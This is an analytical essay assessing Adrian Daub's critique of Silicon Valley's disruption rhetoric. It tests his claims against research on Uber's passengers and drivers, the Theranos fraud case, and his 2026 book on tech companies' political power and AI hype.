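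One weakness here is that Daub assembles the story from several people. Nolan and Croson defended downsizing, Thiel attacked universities, and Facebook supplied the motto about breaking things. The combination may be immune to evidence even if no single person believes all of it. Daub can answer that people who share an ideology often draw on a common stock of arguments and use whichever one they need. That is plausible, but it makes his claim harder to test. The best evidence would be one person or company giving incompatible defences as events changed.

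The story also has limited influence on people who do not accept it. Current Affairs describes Philly Fighting Covid, a start-up run by a 22-year-old graduate student with no healthcare background, which took on part of Philadelphia's vaccination effort. He told employees to stop using best practices and dismissed technical questions from people with more clinical experience. For a time the city trusted him, which fits Daub's account of how disruption can replace credentials. But officials judged the start-up on its performance as a vaccination clinic, found that it had failed, and ended the arrangement in January 2021.

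### The comparison with theodicy

A photograph on Flickr has the title *Disruption is a theodicy of hypercapitalism* above an extract from the *New York Times* review of Daub's book. The person who posted it did not credit the phrase to anyone. "Hypercapitalism" loosely means capitalism that has spread into nearly every part of life. *A Glass King* (2019), an essay on theodicy and modernity, takes its definition of theodicy from Immanuel Kant, who described it as a defence of the creator's highest wisdom against the charge that the world contains things that seem to defeat any wise purpose, such as undeserved suffering.

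A believer who is certain that God is just has to find a reason for every evil. Suffering may be a punishment or a test, or it may serve a good that nobody can yet see. More suffering requires more explanation but does not make the believer less certain. In the phrase on Flickr, innovation takes the place of God. Someone certain that disruption leads to progress will explain lost jobs as necessary for a better future and conclude that the displaced firms brought it on themselves, just as Job's friends in the Bible tell him that he must have sinned to have lost so much.

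The comparison with theodicy shows how belief in disruption can survive any amount of bad news, but it is misleading about responsibility. Theodicy tries to explain evils that no one could have prevented, as well as those that people choose. A company that cuts its drivers' pay has made a decision and could have made another. Talking about disruption as if it were providence helps to hide that choice, and a critic who adopts the religious comparison too eagerly may hide it too. The term "theodicy" can also be applied very broadly. *A Glass King* proposes that the concept of modernity is itself a theodicy, and if that is right, the label is not unique to the technology industry.

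### Did these ideas influence anyone?

In *What Tech Calls Thinking by Adrian Daub*, the software developer Tom MacWright objects that Daub's book does not engage with the influences technologists cite. He complains that Daub claims technologists don't read certain thinkers but are heavily influenced by them. MacWright also thinks Daub wants technologists to connect with academic ideas but criticizes them when they do. When the designer David Kelley mentions the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs in a talk, Daub treats the reference as ornament, but MacWright thinks it makes sense in context.

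If MacWright is right, Daub has a self-justifying story of his own, in which a founder who cites no one has amnesia and a founder who cites someone is showing off. MacWright admits he could not get through the book, and he calls it "directionally right". But Dispatches' *Slipping Into Something More Comfortable*, a review from the socialist left, also says Daub reads too much into Kelley's remark. Two critics with different complaints picked out the same example, so Daub has probably been unfair to Kelley.

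The charge of contradiction is easier to answer. According to The American Spectator, Daub says that Mark Zuckerberg and his peers seldom thought about the ideas behind their work until they were important enough to need to "contextualize what they're doing". At that stage they could have picked up the ideas from speeches and magazine articles without having read Schumpeter, so the two claims are consistent. But if founders adopted the ideas afterwards, the ideas did not cause what they had already done. Daub's history then helps to explain why the public and the press found the companies' conduct acceptable, but not why the companies behaved as they did.

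Thiel's case does not clearly support either side. Daub gives most of a chapter to René Girard, who held that people learn what to desire by imitating one another, and Dispatches notes that Thiel has described Girard's influence on him in an interview. So Daub does examine at least one influence that a technologist cites. But Thiel encountered Girard as a student at Stanford, years before he founded a company, so he can hardly have adopted those ideas only to explain his success.

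Dispatches objects instead that Daub enjoys mocking the industry's ideas so much that he often neglects the profit motive behind them. It argues that companies want to avoid paying for employees or moderating content, and would find some justification for this even without Schumpeter's ideas. This is probably true of their motives, but it doesn't explain why a particular justification succeeds. For example, conference audiences applaud companies for "disrupting transport" but not for wanting to pay drivers less, though both descriptions fit some business models equally well.

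Daub uses chosen examples, not a systematic survey of how people use the word "disruption". City Journal (2020) calls him "sloppy, uncharitable, and immature" and says some reporting would have helped him. A survey could take a few hundred speeches, investor letters and statements to legislators, and count how often the speaker blames the people who lose or asks for an exemption from a rule. Daub's examples can show that the self-justifying story exists and how its parts fit together, but not that it is the usual meaning of disruption or that people in technology use it more than politicians or bankers do.

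Daub admits that a literature professor has a stake in continuity. He earns his living by persuading students that old books still matter, and he does so at one of the universities that disrupters would like to replace. This is a reason for caution when he plays down what is new, but it doesn't prove him wrong, just as taxi drivers' interest in their fares doesn't prove them wrong about Uber.

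## Testing the argument on Uber, Theranos and Daub's later work

Daub's remarks about Uber are specific enough to check. In a passage that *Evolution or Revolution 3* quotes, he says that hailing a cab is still much the same experience, while Uber has got rid of steady jobs, unions and "anyone other than Uber's making money on the whole enterprise". When he published this in 2020, economists had been studying Uber for about five years, often with the company's own data.

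### Uber's passengers

In *Using Big Data to Estimate Consumer Surplus* (2016), Peter Cohen and colleagues estimated how much passengers gained from UberX, Uber's cheaper standard service. Uber multiplies its fares when demand is high. It calculated the multiplier precisely but rounded it before showing it to passengers, so one at 1.249 saw 1.2 and another at 1.251 saw 1.3 under practically the same conditions. The economists compared how many people booked on either side of such thresholds, using nearly 50 million observations from four American cities, and used the difference to estimate how much more passengers would have been willing to pay. Passengers gained about $1.60 in benefit beyond each dollar they spent, so someone who paid $10 would on average have paid $26 rather than go without UberX. The total benefit for 2015 was $2.9 billion in the four cities and, by a rough extrapolation,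 $6.8 billion nationwide.

Uber employed some of these economists. Their method also measures what people will pay for a ride right away, which is probably more than they would pay if they had a year to make other arrangements. Uber was losing money at the time, so its investors were in effect funding part of the benefit. But even half of $6.8 billion is a large benefit from a service that changed the ride itself very little.

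For some passengers, Uber changed whether a ride came at all, a difference Daub would overlook if he replied that a cheaper cab is still a cab. For *Ridehail Revolution* (2018), Anne Brown had students of different ethnic backgrounds take about 1,700 trips in Los Angeles. Black riders were 73 per cent more likely than white riders to have a taxi trip cancelled, and they waited between 6 and 15 minutes longer. On Uber and its rival Lyft, these gaps nearly disappeared. *Racial and Gender Discrimination in Transportation Network Companies* (Ge et al., 2016), however, found that Uber drivers in Boston cancelled more than twice as often on passengers with African American-sounding names. Daub's description therefore fits a white passenger in midtown Manhattan better than a Black passenger in Los Angeles.

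### Uber's drivers

Most taxi drivers in large American cities already lacked steady jobs before Uber arrived. New York's drivers had a union from the 1960s and took a share of the fares, but in 1979 the city let fleets lease cabs by the shift, and leasing soon became normal there and elsewhere. A driver who leases pays a fixed fee, buys the petrol and keeps whatever is left, which on a bad day may be nothing. These drivers were generally independent contractors, without sick pay or a legal right to bargain collectively. The New York Taxi Workers Alliance, founded in 1998, organised them anyway, mostly through strikes and pressure on the city.

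Uber did make taxi drivers poorer. Thor Berger, Chinchih Chen and Carl Benedikt Frey (2018), in *Drivers of Disruption?*, compared changes in American cities after Uber arrived with changes in cities it had not yet reached. Taxi drivers' earnings fell by about 10 per cent relative to those in the other cities, but the number of taxi jobs did not fall.

Estimates of what Uber drivers earn depend heavily on what the researcher subtracts. Jonathan Hall, an Uber economist, and Alan Krueger found that drivers made about $19 an hour in late 2014, against about $13 for employed taxi drivers and chauffeurs, but they did not subtract the cost of running a car from the Uber figure. Lawrence Mishel, writing for the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the unions, calculated in *Uber and the Labor Market* (2018) that drivers kept $11.77 an hour after Uber's fees and car expenses. He put the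 equivalent wage at $9.21 after allowing for the extra taxes and missing benefits of the self-employed. A team led by Stephen Zoepf at MIT published a median of $3.37 in 2018, then raised it to $8.55 after Uber's chief economist objected to how they had read a survey question. Earnings are low in all the estimates that subtract costs, which differ mostly in the amount.

Drivers also benefit from flexible hours, which an hourly pay figure leaves out. Keith Chen and colleagues (2019), in *The Value of Flexible Work*, used records of when drivers chose to work to estimate the lowest pay each would accept at different hours. They found that drivers gained more than twice as much from the arrangement as they would have from less flexible work. Flexibility matters most to people who drive a few hours a week around another job or a child's school day, and less to someone who drives sixty hours a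 week to pay off a car loan.

Uber's drivers waste less time than taxi drivers. In *Disruptive Change in the Taxi Business* (2016), Judd Cramer and Krueger found that Los Angeles taxis carried a passenger for about 41 per cent of the miles they drove, and UberX cars for about 64 per cent. In New York, where people can hail a cab on any busy street, both taxi and UberX drivers had a passenger roughly half the time. They attributed Uber's advantage to its matching of drivers to passengers, its size, its flexible hours and inefficient taxi rules, some of which force drivers who drop a passenger in the next town to come back empty.

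Hall, John Horton and Daniel Knoepfle found in *Pricing in Designed Markets* that when Uber raised fares, drivers' hourly earnings rose only briefly. Drivers worked longer hours while passengers took fewer trips, so each driver waited longer between fares, and after about eight weeks hourly earnings had returned to their earlier level. For much the same reason, if anyone with a suitable car can log on, the gains from keeping drivers busier will probably go mostly to passengers and the company.

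### Licences, profits and Christensen's verdict

Taxi licences did severely restrict competition in some cities. New York capped its cabs in 1937, and the number of licences, called medallions, stayed at 11,787 for decades until the city began to sell a few more in the 1990s. Their scarcity made them valuable, and by 2014 a medallion cost more than $1 million. Prices then collapsed. Many of those hurt were immigrant drivers who had borrowed to buy a medallion. Uber was only partly to blame. A *New York Times* investigation in 2019 found that lenders had pushed drivers into reckless loans while prices rose fivefold and drivers' incomes barely changed.

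The licences also help explain why Uber succeeded when Christensen's theory implied it should fail. Christensen, Raynor and McDonald argued in 2015 that Uber was a sustaining innovation, not a disruptive one in their sense, because it launched in San Francisco, which already had plenty of taxi customers, and offered them a ride that was usually better and often no more expensive. They thought regulation was a large part of the reason Uber won anyway, because cities controlled entry and prices, so taxi firms had rarely innovated and could not respond quickly. They allowed that Uber might be disrupting the limousine trade, where its service was cheaper and plainer.

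This supports both Uber's complaint about the old rules and Daub's critique. Uber succeeded partly because taxi firms had to obey rules that Uber often ignored until cities changed them, so the double standard Daub objects to benefited Uber financially.

Daub is least accurate about profits. When he wrote that nobody but Uber made money, Uber was losing billions. It had operating losses of about $29 billion between 2016 and 2022 and made its first annual operating profit, $1.1 billion, in 2023. It reported a net profit for 2018, but only because it had sold businesses abroad. For most of Uber's history, then, its investors subsidized its passengers. Daub's sentence works better as a prediction, because Uber could raise fares and its share of them once it had fewer rivals to outspend.

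A narrower claim holds up, that taxi work was already insecure when Uber arrived and that Uber spent heavily to keep it that way. After California passed a law that would have made many gig workers employees, Uber and similar companies spent more than $200 million on Proposition 22, a ballot measure to exempt their drivers. About 59 per cent of voters approved it in November 2020. Uber also did not get rid of unions permanently. Massachusetts voters gave ride-hailing drivers a route to collective bargaining in 2024, and California passed a similar law in 2025.

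### Theranos

Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos in 2003 after dropping out of Stanford, and promised to run a wide range of medical tests on a few drops of blood from a finger. In October 2015 John Carreyrou reported in the *Wall Street Journal* that the company used its own device for only a small share of its tests and ran most of them on ordinary machines. Holmes appeared that day on *Mad Money*, a television programme about investing, and said this is what happens when you work to change things: "First they think you're crazy, then they fight you", and then you change the world.

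Holmes's reply treats an accusation as a sign of success, since any report of fraud, true or false, would count as the stage at which "they fight you." Daub reads it as a demand that regulators make a fictional technology real. On this reading, Holmes was asking regulators, whose job was to find out whether the device worked, to act as if it already did.

That fits the interview better than it fits everything Theranos did. Holmes wanted approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as well as leniency. She had publicly supported FDA review of blood tests, and in July 2015 the agency cleared one Theranos test, for herpes. She also borrowed the authority of established companies. At her trial she admitted adding the logos of Pfizer and another drug company to reports she sent to investors and partners. Some of these people evidently wanted reassurance from the industry Theranos was supposed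 to overturn, so the story of the lone disrupter was not enough.

It did not stop the inspectors either. Federal officials warned in January 2016 that practices at a Theranos laboratory put patients in immediate jeopardy, and in July they revoked its certificate and barred Holmes from running a laboratory for two years. The company closed in 2018. According to Fortune (2025), its technology never worked.

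In January 2022 a jury convicted Holmes of conspiracy and wire fraud. She was sentenced to eleven and a quarter years in prison and ordered to pay $452 million in restitution, according to The Standard's *Theranos founder Elizabeth Holmes asks Trump to commute her prison sentence*. She entered prison in May 2023. A federal appeals court upheld the conviction in February 2025 and then refused to reconsider. According to Baron's *Theranos felon Elizabeth Holmes loses again in court*, that left her few options beyond the Supreme Court or a presidential pardon. She asked President Trump to commute the sentence, and the request was still pending in January 2026. In September 2026 she was reportedly approved to move to a halfway house from August 2027, according to *Elizabeth Holmes reportedly approved to move to halfway house next year* (Faheid, 2026). Ramesh Balwani, the other executive convicted,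 received nearly thirteen years, and the Supreme Court has declined to hear his appeal, according to Law360's *Justices Won't Hear Ex-Theranos Exec's Conviction Challenge*.

The Theranos case shows both the power of the disruption story and its limits. Investors once valued the company at $9 billion, and patients received unreliable results for years before anyone stopped it. But fraud law covers only statements that a court can check, such as a founder's claims about what a machine can do, and not her promise to change the world. The jury convicted Holmes on four counts, all for defrauding investors, and acquitted her on the counts concerning patients, so the law protected investors more clearly than patients. The acquittals show that prosecutors failed to prove she meant to defraud patients, but not that patients were unharmed.

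Holmes still presents herself as a pioneer. When Trump promoted a plan to make hospitals and insurers publish their prices, she wrote in a January 2026 post that Theranos had done this ten years earlier (Fortune, 2026). Theranos did publish its prices, but it was selling tests that didn't work.

### Does anyone still need the story?

Reviewing Daub's first book in 2020, Scott McLemee suspected that belief in disruption as a good thing, or even as a meaningful change, was already "an artifact of a more naïve era". Pew Research Center surveys support him. The share of Americans who thought technology companies had a positive effect on the country fell from 71 per cent in 2015 to 50 per cent in 2019.

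Daub now makes a similar argument in *What Tech Calls Governing*, published in German in March 2026 and in English that August. In a passage quoted by Stanford University, he writes that companies have stopped promising us the world and are content to dominate it: "Their power of persuasion has run out; raw power remains." His opening image is a billboard beside the highway through Silicon Valley, telling drivers that their AI agent needs a workflow engine. In *The Billboards of Silicon Valley*, Daub (2026) says he could not work out what he was supposed to do in response. He thinks this is typical of an industry that no longer cares whether ordinary people understand it. Seven technology companies made up about 12 per cent of the value of the S&P 500 share index in 2020 and 35 per cent in 2025. In his view, they feared regulation in the 2010s and have since either defeated the regulators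 or acquired them.

In an interview with Gazetteer SF, *Adrian Daub knows what tech wants from politics*, Daub distinguishes dominating people from governing them. He explains that people who receive an order may carry it out gladly, grumble or quietly change it, and that someone who governs has to deal with the result. He thinks the technology elite wants "control without responsibility", in which the person in control doesn't have to deal with the result. A mayor who closes a bus route has to face the passengers at the next election, while an owner who removes a feature from a social network may never hear from the people who relied on it.

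Daub traces this attitude partly to the pandemic. In early 2020 investors and founders offered apps, contact-tracing software and 3D printers that were supposed to make masks and ventilators. Little of it helped. He notes that Elon Musk sent Californian hospitals machines for treating sleep apnoea instead of the ventilators he had promised, although Mount Sinai hospital in New York did convert such machines into ventilators. Daub credits the FDA and the pharmaceutical industry with the real breakthroughs. That is fair as a judgement on Silicon Valley's gadgets, but incumbents do not deserve all the credit. Two young companies, BioNTech and Moderna, developed the first successful vaccines with a technology that had never produced an approved one, and governments and large firms then helped them test, make and distribute the doses.

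Daub also argues that the pandemic humiliated billionaires, because lockdowns treated them like everyone else and allowed their employees to stay at home. In May 2020 Musk announced that he was reopening Tesla's Californian factory against county rules, and asked that the authorities arrest only him. In Daub's reading, the boss was posing as a rebel on behalf of workers he was exposing to a virus, which Daub finds structurally indistinguishable from how Trump governs in 2026. The example is good evidence that Musk was defiant but weaker evidence that he felt humiliated, since he also had an obvious commercial reason to restart production and Daub has no direct access to his feelings.

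In Straight White American Jesus' *The Sunday Interview* (2026), a podcast, Daub limits the charge to the most visible billionaires and investors and says that the rest of the industry has hardly moved politically. He found that Trump gained only a few thousand votes between 2020 and 2024 in the three counties where most of its employees live, while more Democrats stayed at home. In its summary of *What Tech Calls Governing*, the publisher Suhrkamp goes much further and claims that Silicon Valley has seized power in the United States. Daub sees this power as partly a sign of weakness, because companies that once sold to the whole world have tied themselves to one government and one party. He expects them to regret it when that party loses.

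### Artificial intelligence and the 2020 argument

Daub says little about what AI can do, explaining that he is a literature professor. He is interested in what people use it to say. As he told Gazetteer SF, the promise of AI in popular culture is that "what's in your head can go straight into reality", without the noise of living and working with others. A manager with an idea normally needs employees, who may object that the idea is illegal or that customers will hate it. In this picture, AI removes both the employees and their objections. Daub also complains that enthusiasts make themselves bystanders to their own power by describing AI as a force of nature that will act almost on its own. He answers that societies have always made choices about technology, such as where a railway should run or who may own a printing press.

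Daub is sensibly cautious about AI's abilities, but not always consistently. He calls the current boom a hype cycle and expects companies to end up using AI for a limited set of tasks once valuations fall. Whether that happens depends largely on what the systems can do, which he cannot establish by reading the rhetoric closely, and they already do a good deal of skilled work. His point about choice does not depend on this forecast, because a very capable technology leaves people with more to decide about who uses it and who is left worse off.

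Describing AI as a force of nature also departs from the story Daub described in 2020, in which a disrupter chooses a target and takes credit for overturning it. No one gets credit or blame for a force of nature. In this respect the language of AI is closer to Schumpeter's gale, although Schumpeter, unlike people who describe AI this way, said where he thought the gale was heading.

Much of the 2026 argument extends the earlier one. Billionaires still present themselves as outsiders and expect exemptions. Daub also finds a new form of what he had called creative amnesia in powerful people who play down their own expertise. But he has changed his position on persuasion. If the companies no longer need to persuade anyone, a story that wins public consent matters much less than he thought in 2020.

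Daub may have given up on persuasion too quickly. Proposition 22 passed a month after his first book came out, though with a great deal of money behind it. In the same interview with Gazetteer SF, he says that people learned to talk of "Uberizing" public services, and that this way of thinking led to the Department of Government Efficiency, Musk's attempt to run the federal government like a start-up. That is persuasion, even if it worked on a president and his supporters rather than the general public. The favourable sense of "disruption" has also outlived the more naive era, at least in its critics' descriptions. *Buch über „Teslokratie“* (Baurhenn, 2026), a German review of a book about Musk's style of rule, appeared under a headline to the effect that disruption counts as a virtue and slowness as failure.

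Other evidence favours Daub. The Decoder's *In Silicon Valley, pure capitalism rules again* summarises the journalist Jacob Silverman's view that technology leaders have dropped their moral language and are almost relieved to be ordinary businessmen again. Daub's own best example is the metaverse, the virtual world that Facebook's owner promoted as inevitable from 2021. Most people declined to enter it, and they could do so simply by not buying a headset. A civil servant whose agency was closed by a start-up enthusiast, or a driver whose status was fixed by a ballot measure, cannot refuse so easily. Companies have less need to persuade people who cannot refuse.
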